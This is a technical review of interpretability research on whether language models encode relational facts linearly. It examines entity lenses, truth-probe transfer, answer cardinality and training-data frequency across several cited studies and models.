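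Although the subspaces differ, the arrangement of the concepts inside them appears similar. Sakata and colleagues treated each domain's parent directions as a cloud of points and recorded how clusters merge and loops form as a ball around each point grows. They then computed the distance between these summaries, where a smaller distance means a more similar shape. The distance averaged 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text, such as film reviews. Some of the similarity between hierarchical domains could come from shared processing, because their points had gone through an inverted map, averaging and rescaling, while the points for the nouns were hidden states taken directly from the model.

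### Does truth have one direction?

The same ambiguity arises in research on truth, where probes try to separate true statements from false ones, or right answers from wrong ones, along a single direction. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that probes for right answers transferred between three sets of factual questions but mostly failed between fields such as biology and mathematics. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes for truth in Llama-3.3-70B transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The wording of the statements is unlikely to explain such transfer in general: in one test reported in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a classifier that used only wording scored 0.50, which is chance, while published probes scored 0.96 and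 0.99. Transfer can also depend on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" got negated statements systematically backwards at layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, but not in the middle layers. The probes of Ying and colleagues did little better than chance when a model changed its answer to agree with the user, but a probe trained on all the domains together worked for all of them. They take this as evidence that a general truth direction exists. The direction that probe learned could also be a sum of separate directions, like A P₁ + B P₂, and Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all their tasks did about as well as the sum of the probes for each task.

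### Predicting linearity from the subject alone

The type of subject also matters because models know different things about countries, companies and people. Rohweder and colleagues tested whether they could predict how well an LRE works for a relation without using the relation at all. Their entity lens, which averages Jacobians over several reference subjects of one type, such as countries, in the prompt "… is known for", comes in two versions:

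noncontrastive lens(s) = mean of Jᵢ s

contrastive lens(s) = mean of Jᵢ (s − sᵢ)

The contrastive version subtracts what the new country shares with the reference countries, so for Russia it should bring out "vodka" and "Kremlin" instead of "Europe".

For each subject, the researchers decoded the lens into a ranking of the whole vocabulary. Separately, they asked the model the relation's question and looked up the rank of its answer in the lens's list. A relation's score is

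score = − median of log₁₀(rank)

so a higher score means that the answer typically ranks nearer the top. For a city's country, the median rank in OLMo-3-7B was about 3. It was about 50 for a landmark's country and about 15,000 for a person's mother. The lens used layer 17 for every relation, with no tuning.

Across 28 relations, the contrastive lens's score and the LRE's faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.7355. Eleven of these relations have people as subjects, so those eleven alone might have produced the correlation. Leaving out each type of subject in turn still gave correlations between 0.696 and 0.799. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that linear decodability depends largely on the information already in the subject's state, and less on the relation.

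The result was weaker in some of the other six models. For comparison, the researchers tried the logit lens, which applies the prediction head directly to the subject's state.

| Model | Contrastive lens | Noncontrastive lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
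| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

All the correlations for the entity lens are positive, but in Qwen3 8B and GPT-J the logit lens, which needs no Jacobians, predicted faithfulness better. The prompt also affects the correlations a lot. With the prompt used for OLMo-3, the contrastive lens had a correlation of only 0.34 in Qwen3 8B. The researchers noticed that subjects at the start of the text had unusually large hidden states, so they put a line break before the subject, which raised the correlation to 0.66. Eight variants of the prompt gave values from 0.24 to 0.73. The figures for GPT-J, Pythia and Qwen3.8 27B also come from prompts with this line break.

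### Is a salient answer a linear one?

Rohweder and colleagues explain the correlation by salience. If the name of a city immediately evokes its country, the country is already prominent in the city's hidden state, and a linear map can extract it. Few people are known for who their mother is, so the mother's name is not prominent enough in the person's hidden state for a linear map to extract.

They checked this without the lens by letting OLMo-3 write freely. For each subject, the model continued "… is best known for" and "Here are some facts about …" for 90 tokens each. They then recorded whether the correct object appeared in either text. The country appeared for 96% of cities and the sport for 69% of athletes, compared with 11% for fathers and 10% for mothers. Over 14 relations, this measure correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens placed the correct object in its top five. Constellations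 were an exception, since the model mentioned the right one for 48% of stars but the lens ranked it in the top five for only 6%, probably because many star names are easy to confuse with other things.

This check links salience to the lens, and the main result links the lens to faithfulness, but neither shows that salience causes an LRE to work. The prompt can also miss information that a hidden state holds, such as the gender of a person's first name, because people aren't known for that. The lens's predictions err in one direction for relations with very few possible objects and in the opposite direction for relations with very many.

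The salience explanation also fits individual facts poorly. If salience determines whether a map can extract an answer, the map for a relation should do best on the subjects whose answers the lens ranks highest. Rohweder and colleagues computed this correlation for each relation and found a median of only 0.235, with values from −0.401 for universities to 0.664. They attribute the weak correlations to shared first tokens and mistaken identities in the data. These plausibly explain the worst cases, but until somebody repeats the test on cleaner data, the evidence for salience comes mainly from comparing whole relations.

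The lens also does not show whether types need separate maps, because Rohweder and colleagues always estimated the lens from subjects of the right type when they predicted faithfulness. They did not measure how much worse a lens built from people would predict the results for countries.

One of their side experiments does compare groups within a type. It took 61 French speakers and looked for the word "French" in the lens's ranking, using different sets of eight reference subjects. With the noncontrastive lens, the median rank was 55 when the Jacobians came from other French speakers and 64 when they came from speakers of other languages. The two groups' matrices performed almost equally well, which is some evidence against a separate map for each nationality. With the contrastive lens, the median rank was 47 when the references spoke other languages and 665 when they spoke French, because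 subtracting other French speakers removes what they all share. A researcher who used only the contrastive lens could easily mistake this effect of the subtraction for a difference between the groups' maps.

### Several maps within one relation

The most direct way to decide whether a relation needs several maps is to fit one map to all its subjects and separate maps to groups of them, then compare the two approaches on held-out subjects. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Semantic Hierarchies via Word Embeddings*, did something close to this for the relation "is a", but with word vectors instead of a language model's hidden states. They trained the vectors on a Chinese encyclopedia of about 780 million words. The offset from "carpenter" to "laborer" resembled the one from "clown" to "actor" but not the one from "gold fish" to "fish". When they plotted the offsets for many pairs,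 animals and occupations formed separate clusters.

They therefore grouped 15,247 word pairs by their offsets and fitted a matrix to each group by least squares. They had already separated direct pairs, such as dragonfly and insect, from indirect ones, such as dragonfly and animal, since one matrix cannot map "dragonfly" to both. To judge whether a new word x is a kind of y, they chose the group whose average offset was closest to y − x. They accepted the pair if that group's matrix mapped x close enough to y.

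Several matrices worked better than one on the development data, which included 312 true pairs. The best result came from 20 groups of direct pairs and 5 groups of indirect ones. The full method reached an F1 score of 0.74 on separate test data, but the paper doesn't report a single matrix's score there. The number of groups was also chosen on the same development data, so the advantage may be smaller than it looks.

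These groups depend on the offset y − x, so they are not types of subject, either. Choosing a group requires knowing the object, which means the method can check a proposed answer but cannot produce one from the subject alone. *BigCilin* (2022), which describes a Chinese knowledge graph built with the same technique, argues that fruit and animals need different matrices because they are different types of entity. The clusters make this a reasonable guess, but Fu and colleagues did not test it by grouping the words by type.

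No published study appears to have compared a single map with separate maps for each type of subject on a language model's hidden states. A fair comparison would need some care, because separate maps have more parameters in total and fewer examples each. They can also do better by learning the most common answer for each type. A useful control would split the same subjects into random groups of the same sizes and fit a map to each group. If maps for people and cities beat the single map but maps for random groups do not, the type of subject matters. Most relations in the data of Hernandez and colleagues have only one broad type of subject, such as people or companies, so the test would first need relations with several types.

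## Does a relation break up by its objects?

A probe with separate weights for "trumpet", "guitar" and every other instrument is the same kind of classifier as a linear map W s + b, which uses one matrix for all of them. The two are just written differently, so the probe's separate weights don't show that the relation is divided by its objects.

### One map is one direction per object

Normalization aside, the prediction head scores each candidate t using its output word vector u_t:

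score(t) = u_t · (W s + b) = (Wᵀ u_t) · s + u_t · b

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. The map therefore gives each object a direction in the space of subject states, w_t = Wᵀ u_t, and a constant, c_t = u_t · b. The object with the highest w_t · s + c_t wins.

The conversion also works in reverse. Suppose a probe has a direction and a constant for each of k objects. Let the rows of U be the objects' output vectors, the rows of V be the probe's directions, and c be the vector of its constants. A single map with matrix W and constant vector b gives the same scores if U W = V and U b = c. If the output vectors are linearly independent, some matrix U⁺ satisfies U U⁺ = I, so W = U⁺ V and b = U⁺ c solve both equations. This can work as long as k is no larger than the dimension of the output state, which is 4,096 in GPT-J. The longest list of objects in the data of Hernandez and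 colleagues contains 968 fathers.

*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* defines linearity in two ways, with a matrix for each question and with a weight vector for each allowed answer, and treats the second as a special case. The two definitions agree only when the choice is among listed objects. Faithfulness is harder to achieve because the top word must score higher than every other word in the vocabulary, and the matrix built from U⁺ does not limit the scores of unlisted words.

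A relation could still break up by its objects if one of them needed two directions. Suppose that soccer players lie at −1 along a line through the subject states, rugby players at 0 and American football players at 1, and that the model answers "football" for both outer groups and "rugby" for the middle one. Separate directions for the two kinds of football could produce these answers, but a single direction couldn't. The difference between two linear scores is linear, so if "football" scores higher than "rugby" at two subject states, it also scores higher at every point on the straight line between them.

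### Running the map backwards

In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu found another way to turn an LRE into one direction per object. Their directions, which they call linear relational concepts, are averages of W† (o − b) scaled to length 1. Sakata and colleagues later used them for hierarchies. Take "located in France", where o is the model's state for "France". If the map is accurate, o is close to W s + b, where s is the state for a French city, so W† (o − b) is close to W† W s. This is the city's state restricted to the directions that most affect the map's output. The concept is therefore roughly the state for a typical French city with the irrelevant parts removed, and it generally differs from Wᵀ u_t, the direction that the map itself uses for scoring.

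Chanin and colleagues changed the LRE in two ways. They averaged over all the tokens of an object, which separates "Bill Gates" from "Bill Clinton", and they read the object's state before the final layer, at layer 21 of Llama2-7b. They computed each map from 20 examples and kept 192 directions when inverting it. Sakata and colleagues adopted their classification and editing tests. An edit succeeds if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, which is easier than the test of Hernandez and colleagues, which requires the new object to be the top answer.

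The table compares the method with a linear support vector machine (a standard trained classifier) and the plain average of the subject states for each object. The second row keeps the original LRE's final layer and first token.

| Method | Llama2-7b, accuracy | Llama2-7b, edits | GPT-J, accuracy | GPT-J, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear relational concept | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Same, final layer and first token | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
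| Support vector machine | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Average of subject states | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The evidence that the concepts outperform the support vector machine is stronger for editing than for classification. On pooled test facts, the concepts produced significantly more successful edits in all five random splits of the data, in both models. Their classification accuracy was significantly higher in every split for Llama2-7b, but in GPT-J the support vector machine did better in two of the five. In Llama2-7b, nearly all of the gain in accuracy comes from the choice of layer and tokens, since the version closest to the original LRE scores 0.74, against 0.73 for the support vector machine. The support vector machine also had no constant term, and the researchers rescaled its directions to length 1, which may have reduced its accuracy.

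Another experiment computed the map from a single example, which had either the same object as the test case or a different one. In Llama2-7b, accuracy was 0.31 with the same object and 0.69 with a different one. The scores for edits were similar, at 0.31 and 0.70. We would expect the opposite if each object had its own matrix, because a French city should then give the best map for "located in France". Chanin and colleagues write that they do not yet understand the result.

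The algebra suggests a reason. For a map computed at a single city s₁, the constant is b = F(s₁) − J s₁, so

J† (o − b) = J† (o − F(s₁)) + J† J s₁

If s₁ is in France, o and F(s₁) are nearly equal and the first term almost vanishes. This leaves a partial copy of one city's state, much of which has nothing to do with France. If s₁ is in Japan, the first term contains the difference between France and Japan. The low score is therefore weak evidence about whether French cities have a different matrix. The high score is more informative, because a matrix computed at a subject with one object gave useful directions for other objects.

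These tests cover only objects that appear more than once in the data. Chanin and colleagues dropped one-to-one relations such as capitals and required at least one training example for every object. A CEO who runs a single company could therefore never appear in the test set. The data has only 11 more companies than CEOs, so the test set could include at most 11 companies.

### Are there too many possible answers?

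Hernandez and colleagues suspected that their maps failed for relations such as company and CEO because these relations had too many possible answers. Their results for GPT-J give mixed support for this idea.

| Relation | Possible answers | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark and its continent | 5 | 56% |
| Athlete and position | 14 | 42% |
| Country and its largest city | 24 | 92% |
| Product and its maker | 30 | 31% |
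| Verb and its past tense | 76 | 95% |
| Adjective and its antonym | 95 | 69% |
| Company and its headquarters | 163 | 21% |
| Company and its CEO | 287 | 6% |
| Person and mother | 962 | 14% |
| Person and father | 968 | 7% |

All four relations with more than 100 answers did badly. Below 100, the number of answers predicts little about how well a relation does. For example, past tenses did far better than continents. Word forms are a special case because the object resembles the subject, but the largest cities of countries don't resemble the countries' names.

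Geometry does not forbid a linear map with many answers, even in two dimensions. Place the output vectors of m answers at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, and suppose that the map sends every subject exactly to its answer. The correct answer then scores 1 and its neighbours score cos(2π/m), so the right answer always wins, by a margin of

1 − cos(2π/m)

When the number of answers m is large, the margin is close to 2π²/m², so ten times as many answers make it a hundred times smaller. Real maps don't hit their targets exactly, but an error can't change the answer if it is smaller than the distance from the target to the nearest boundary with a neighbour. That distance is sin(π/m), which shrinks more slowly than the margin as m grows.

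| Answers | Margin in score | Safe error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 0.003 |

Additional dimensions remove most of this crowding. In d dimensions, d answers can be mutually perpendicular, so every wrong answer scores 0 and the margin is 1. Random directions do nearly as well. With 1,000 of them in 4,096 dimensions, the highest-scoring wrong answer typically scores about 0.05, leaving a margin of about 0.95. If a relation had only 200 dimensions to itself, the margin would still be about 0.77.

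A poor arrangement of the answers' vectors can prevent one answer from ever scoring highest. If one answer's vector is a weighted average of the others, its score is the same weighted average of their scores and can never exceed the highest of them. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) illustrates this with four classes in two dimensions, but concludes that most users of language models need not worry about it.

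When GPT-J names a CEO correctly, its prediction head picks that name from the entire vocabulary using the same kind of linear score, so the output space can distinguish between CEOs. The difficulty must therefore arise earlier, between the company's state and the output state. The directions for different CEOs may be close together in the company's state, where much other information about the company would act as noise. The name might also not be in that state at all, if the model retrieves it by another path.

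A model may get some parents right by guessing the most famous person with the same surname, rather than by recalling a stored fact. Chanin and colleagues report that GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any made-up person called Eastwood. The guess differs for each surname, so a map computed from eight families might not reproduce it for a ninth.

### Comparing few answers with many

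Rohweder and colleagues separated the effect of the answers from that of the subject's state. Their entity lens scores each relation by how prominent the model's answers are in the subjects' states, and they fitted a straight line to predict faithfulness from this score. They then identified the relations in OLMo-3-7B that lie furthest from the line and compared the deviations with object cardinality, the mean number of subjects that share an object.

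| Relation | Subjects per object | Faithfulness compared with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| First name and gender | 9.5 | +29 points |
| Person and university | 1.3 | +26 points |
| Landmark and its continent | 189.4 | +24 points |
| Company and its CEO | 1.0 | −26 points |
| Person and mother | 1.0 | −30 points |
| Person and father | 1.0 | −38 points |

Relations with few answers tend to look more linear than the subject's state would suggest, and relations with nearly unique answers less so. The rank correlation between cardinality and deviation across relations was 0.60. Universities are an exception because so many of their names begin with the same token.

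Cardinality, the number of answers, predicts faithfulness only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.36 that could be due to chance. Its correlation with the lens score was just 0.09, and controlling for it slightly raised the correlation between lens score and faithfulness, from 0.74 to 0.76. Cardinality therefore does not account for the link between linearity and what the subject's state contains.

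Cardinality also depends on how many subjects the dataset includes. The data has 19 first names and two genders, which gives a cardinality of 9.5, but a list of 1,900 names would give 950 for the same relation. Capitals and fathers both have a cardinality of 1.0, although one list has 24 answers and the other 968. The map for capitals works well, so a unique object for each subject is not enough to make a map fail.

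### When "Antarctica" is nearly always right

A relation with few answers is easier still if one answer dominates. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) left out the relation between landmarks and continents because 74% of its answers are Antarctica. A map with W set to zero and a constant that favours "Antarctica" would be right for 74% of the landmarks without using any information about them.

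The actual map for GPT-J did worse than that. Its faithfulness was 56%, which is above the 20% expected from choosing one of five continents at random but below the score from always answering "Antarctica", which would have been at least about 69%. The test used only facts that GPT-J got right, and it gave the right continent for about 797 of the 947 landmarks. Even if all 150 of its failures were in Antarctica, about 69% of the remaining landmarks would still be there.

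However, edits computed from the same matrix succeeded 91% of the time, so the matrix does contain usable directions for continents. Merullo and colleagues generally prefer causality to faithfulness because faithfulness is easy to achieve when a model keeps predicting the same token. Causality requires an edit to change the answer, which a constant output cannot do.

The native-language relation has a similar problem. Rohweder and colleagues sampled 100 people from the data and found that 69 were native French speakers. The map for this relation matched GPT-J 65% of the time, which may be no better than always answering "French". The 92% in OLMo-3 is clearly better than that, but by much less than the score alone suggests.

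The simplest check is to compare each map with a rule that always gives the most common answer. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Yuetian Lu and colleagues did this for 28 relations in four models. Their maps, fitted by regression, matched the model's answer for 53% to 56% of held-out subjects on average, while the constant rule matched it for about 20%. Most of the maps' accuracy therefore depends on the subject, although the constant rule may do as well on some individual relations.

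Another check is to compute accuracy separately for each object and then average. Always answering "Antarctica" would be right for every Antarctic landmark and wrong for all the rest, so with five continents its score drops from 74% to 20%. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) used this average to test language models' own answers, on data where more than half of the native languages were French. Always giving the most common object scored 22.0% when averaged over facts and 2.2% when averaged over objects.

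A model's answers can stay skewed even when the data is balanced. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) used a test set with the same number of subjects for every object. The models still favoured a few answers, much as they had on unbalanced data. For each relation, the five most frequent predictions covered more than half of the cases. Since faithfulness compares a map with the model's answers, the constant rule should use the model's most common answer, which may differ from the most common true one.

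In a more direct test, part of their recombination experiment, Rohweder and colleagues kept each anchor but paired it with the entity lens's output for a different subject. The number of correct sports fell from 21 to 3 out of 24, correct positions from 18 to 6, and correct capitals from 7 to 0 out of 22. A map that worked only by elimination would have done equally well with the wrong subject.

A short list of possible answers may also affect how a model responds when it knows nothing about the subject. Lu and colleagues asked four models about 200 invented subjects for each of 15 relations. The better a linear map fitted a relation, the more often the models made up an answer instead of declining, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. When asked for the country of the invented "Tedoso Hall", one model answered "United States".

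A small number of common answers could explain both the good fit and the guessing, so the researchers controlled for the number of objects and for how evenly subjects are spread among them. Linearity usually remained a significant predictor. The exception was a control that combines the two as an effective number of objects, exp(H), where H is the entropy of the answers. Five equally common continents would count as 5, but with 74% of landmarks in Antarctica, the number is at most about 2.5. With this control, the link had the same direction but was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09), so part of it may come from how the answers are distributed.

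### Separate maps for groups of objects

Lu and colleagues also tested whether several maps capture a relation better than one. A single map fitted some facts much better than others, especially in the relations for company headquarters, mothers, fathers and product makers. For the product-maker relation, they used lists of companies to pick out the products of car makers and those of software and technology firms. They fitted a map to each group and compared it with the map for the whole relation on held-out products.

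The separate maps were only slightly better. Averaged over four models, the gain in cosine similarity, the measure of fit, rose by 0.018 for cars and 0.009 for software and technology. In one reported example, the single map's gain for this relation was already 0.92. Cars and software are different types of subject, so this is also a small test of separate maps by subject type.

Even these small improvements may not mean that the model treats the groups differently. A map fitted only to cars can place its average output among car makers, which brings it closer to Toyota or Ford whichever car it is given. A test could rule this out by giving the single map a separate constant for each group while keeping one matrix for both. If the separate maps were still better, the groups would differ in how the model gets from a product to its maker.

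## Does a single map exist only for facts the model has seen often?

The relations with the worst maps, such as company and CEO or person and mother, have hundreds of possible answers. Their facts are also rare in training text. Far fewer documents mention a minor actor with his mother than mention France with Paris. A linear map may form only when a relation's facts appear often enough in training text, regardless of how many answers the relation has.

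### Counting facts in the training data

Merullo and colleagues compared the quality of LREs with how often facts appeared in the models' training data. They analysed 24 of the 25 factual relations in Hernandez and colleagues' data, leaving out the one linking landmarks to continents. A text can express a fact in many ways, so they counted a fact whenever its subject and object appeared together, a shortcut that earlier research had found to be fairly accurate.

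The developers of OLMo, a family of open models, published the training data along with tools for reconstructing the batches in which each model processed it. Merullo and colleagues used these to count the pairs that OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B had seen by any point in training. Searching about two trillion tokens for some 10,000 names took 900 processors about a day. GPT-J's exact batches are not available, so for that model they counted whole documents that contain both names. On OLMo's data, the counts from the two methods had a correlation of 0.99.

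They computed LREs at eight checkpoints, copies of the model saved after between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens of training. They judged the maps mainly by causality, the share of edits that succeed.

Causality correlated strongly (0.82) with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects occurred together. It correlated less with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59). Mean causality exceeded 0.9 when the average number of co-occurrences was above about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish this.

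The stage of training made little difference. Relations that had passed the threshold by the first checkpoint, 2% of the way through training, already had good maps. Some relations below the threshold had good maps too, so a high count predicts a good map more reliably than a low count predicts a bad one.

The link was weaker for eight commonsense relations, with a correlation of 0.42 in OLMo-7B. Co-occurrence is a poorer measure for these relations because a model can learn what a historian does from texts that never contain the phrase "researching history", which is the subject of that fact in the data.

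### Facts that a model knows without a map

Models also recall frequent facts better, so a good map could just mean that the model knows the facts. In OLMo-7B, causality correlated more strongly with co-occurrence (0.82) than with the model's accuracy when given five examples (0.74). But by the end of training, causality and accuracy differed by only 11 points on average.

The clearest exception is the relation between a star and its constellation. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time. A star and its constellation occurred together just 21 times on average in the training set. The model must recall these facts in a way that the LRE does not capture, but Merullo and colleagues do not establish how. Rarity may not be the only cause of the low edit success, since many star names are also ambiguous.

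The relation between foods and their countries of origin showed the opposite pattern. At one stage of training, edits succeeded 65% of the time, although the model's accuracy was 42%. This is possible because an edit needs only directions that stand for the countries. It can switch the answer from Italy to Japan even if the model does not know which dishes are Japanese. Accuracy caught up later in training.

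### Estimating training counts from a map

Many developers release a model's parameters but not its training data. Merullo and colleagues therefore tried to use the quality of the maps to estimate how often a name occurred in the training data. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on faithfulness, causality and the probability of the right answer. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count.

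For relations held out of training, about 70% of the object frequency estimates that used the map scores were correct, roughly 30 points more than without the scores. These estimates were off by a factor of about 8 on average, compared with 67 without the scores.

The researchers then trained the predictor on one model and tested it on the other. The table gives the share of correct estimates.

| Estimated count | Tested on | With map scores | With probabilities and accuracy only | Always the average count |
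|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Object | OLMo-7B | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Subject and object together | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Subject and object together | OLMo-7B | 68% | 60% | 67% |

In OLMo-7B, the map scores predicted co-occurrence hardly better than always guessing the average, even though co-occurrence had the strongest correlation with causality. That correlation is based on averages over whole relations, whereas the predictor estimates the count for each fact. Its errors on individual facts can be large. Prince William and Prince Harry have the same mother, whose name occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's data, but the predictor estimated 5,826 from the fact about William and 131 from the one about Harry.

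### A weaker link in OLMo 3

Rohweder and colleagues also compared frequency with linearity, as a baseline for their entity lens. They counted documents in the data used to train OLMo-3-7B and correlated the counts with faithfulness across 28 relations.

| Frequency of | Merullo and colleagues, causality | Rohweder and colleagues, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object together | 0.82 | 0.46 |
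| Subject | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Object | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The figures for objects are nearly equal, but the link with subject frequency almost disappears and the one with co-occurrence is much weaker.

The choice of score is a likely reason. The map's constant affects the predictions that faithfulness measures, but not the edits that causality measures. If frequent facts give a map good directions without giving it a good constant, frequency will correlate better with causality than with faithfulness. Merullo and colleagues also list a "hard causality" score, which requires the new object to become the model's top answer, so their main results seem to use an easier criterion.

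The relations differ as well. Rohweder and colleagues include guesses based on first names, such as a person's likely religion, for which the LRE matched OLMo-3's answer 97% of the time. Co-occurrence is a doubtful measure for such relations, because a document that contains both "Mohammed" and "Islam" may not be about anyone's religion.

Part of the gap may be statistical. Rohweder and colleagues correlated ranks, while Merullo and colleagues used the ordinary Pearson coefficient, which also depends on the size of the differences. Both correlations are uncertain because they cover so few relations. A rough 95% interval is 0.10 to 0.71 for the 0.46, and 0.62 to 0.92 for the 0.82 if it comes from 24 relations at a single checkpoint. If the 0.82 instead pools the eight checkpoints, some of the correlation comes from training itself, because training both raises the counts and improves the maps.

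The method of counting probably matters less. Rohweder and colleagues counted each document at most once and accepted any distance between the two names, but counts by document and by training sequence agreed closely in the earlier study. A newer model might also have seen most facts so often that extra mentions make no difference, but faithfulness in OLMo-3 still ranges from 5% to 100%, which leaves a lot of variation to explain. Measuring causality for the same OLMo-3 maps would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of score.

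The entity lens predicted faithfulness better (0.74) than any of the frequency measures. Apart from object frequency, the best of these was the share of documents mentioning a relation's subjects that also mention the matching object (0.55). This share is high when texts about the subjects usually mention the object, whether the subjects are famous or obscure. The result therefore fits Rohweder and colleagues' view that a map works when the subject readily evokes the answer. The differences between these measures are small for a sample of 28 relations, and the researchers call the results exploratory.

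### Why frequency might matter

Research on word vectors had already connected frequency with linear structure. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, worked out when a fixed offset leads from every word x in a relation to its partner y. Their theorem uses a measure of how closely two words are associated:

csPMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] + log p(x, y)

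Here p(x, y) is the probability that the words occur near each other. The first term compares this with the probability expected by chance, and the second adds the raw frequency of the pair. If the vectors reproduce the co-occurrence statistics exactly and some other idealized assumptions hold, an offset works only if csPMI is the same for every pair in the relation. The theorem also has two conditions on how different pairs are positioned relative to each other.

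The theorem does not require the pairs to be frequent, and equally rare pairs could satisfy it. Frequency matters in practice because trained vectors reproduce the statistics only approximately, and the errors are smaller for frequent pairs. The table shows some of the results for vectors trained on Wikipedia.

| Relation | Median co-occurrences of a pair | Analogy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| City and state | 4,483 | 74.4% |
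| Well-known country and capital | 3,436.5 | 95.4% |
| Adjective and comparative | 194.5 | 87.2% |
| Adjective and adverb | 46 | 50.0% |
| Country and currency | 19 | 9.2% |

Across the 14 relations tested, accuracy had a rank correlation of about 0.71 with frequency. It also had a correlation of −0.70 with the variance of csPMI within a relation, so uneven association matters about as much as frequency. Cities and states are more frequent than capitals, but their csPMI varies much more from pair to pair, which helps explain their lower accuracy.

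Whether a relation's pairs occur together in the training text may matter less than these figures suggest. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, found that analogies still work when those pairs no longer occur together. They concluded that these co-occurrences are not the main source of the regularity.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) give a possible explanation in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. In their theory, each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female, and each attribute independently affects which words appear nearby. The effects multiply, so their logarithms add, and vectors built from those logarithms are linear in the attributes. The vector for "queen" then equals "king" minus "man" plus "woman". All text about women or royalty helps establish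 these attributes, and removing the passages where "king" and "queen" occur together removes little of that text.

A count of co-occurrences may therefore partly measure how much text there is about the subject and object in general. But such text cannot replace direct mentions for every fact. The attributes "female" and "royal" are nearly enough to identify "queen", but no list of general attributes like these identifies a particular actor's mother.

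For language models, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, analysed a simplified version of next-word prediction. A context fixes some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open, and the next word depends on all of them. If f is the vector for the context and g_t is the output vector of word t, the model's odds are

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = f · (g_queen − g_king)

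Suppose that the odds of female to male are the same for royals and commoners in every context that leaves gender open. Then

f · (g_queen − g_king) = f · (g_woman − g_man)

for all those contexts. The two differences are therefore identical in every direction that these contexts use, and gender has a single direction there.

Real language rarely meets this condition of matched log-odds exactly, but Jiang and colleagues found that the training method is a second cause. When the context determines the gender, the model has to give the wrong word a probability near zero, which requires a large dot product between f and the difference. They proved, for a simplified part of the training problem, that gradient descent pushes all the differences for a concept towards the same direction. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97,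 even though the concepts depended on each other randomly.

Merullo and colleagues call matched log-odds a "frequency-based condition", but it concerns ratios of probabilities, so a concept can satisfy it whether a model has seen ten examples or ten million. The model might estimate these ratios poorly from rare examples, much as word vectors have larger errors for rare pairs, but Jiang and colleagues do not derive a minimum number of examples. Their results also concern the directions of yes-or-no concepts, and do not show when one matrix can map hundreds of subjects to hundreds of objects.

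### An average over a whole relation

Each threshold is an average over a whole relation, so the thresholds do not show that a relation splits in two, with a linear map for its common facts and something non-linear for its rare ones. Suppose a relation has 100 facts, one of which occurs 90,100 times and the others 100 times each. The average is 1,000, which meets OLMo-7B's threshold, although 99 of the facts are far below it. If edits succeed for at least 90% of the subjects, they must work for at least 89 of the 99 rare facts.

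Relations can also differ from each other without any one of them being split. Countries are frequent in text, mostly have short and familiar names, and readily bring their capitals to mind. Obscure people differ in all these respects, so the correlation across relations cannot separate the effect of frequency from the effects of other properties that accompany it. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, for the related reason that they could not afford to retrain the models with different counts.

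One of their side experiments counts against a split. They computed LREs for OLMo-7B from examples that the model answered wrongly and compared them with LREs from correct examples. Faithfulness and causality did not differ notably. If the model processed poorly known subjects completely differently, the Jacobians from the wrongly answered examples should have given a worse map. But a wrong answer is only a rough sign of rarity, and the comparison covers only relations with enough wrong answers.

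Rohweder and colleagues found a hint of the opposite. For their experiment on capitals and largest cities, they added 13 countries, such as Belize and Palau, to nine from the original data. The LRE gave the right capital for 7 of the original nine but only 5 of the added 13, and it got the same numbers right for largest cities. The researchers suggest that the map works less well for countries that are rarer in text.

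With so few countries, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten. Rohweder and colleagues did not sort the countries by how often they occur in the training data, and the combined set includes India and Pakistan. They also did not fit a separate map to the rarer countries, and such a map might have worked.

### How to test for a split

To test this directly, researchers could sort one relation's facts by how often the subject and object occur together in the training data. They would fit one map to the common facts and another to the rare facts, then test both maps on rare facts not used for fitting.

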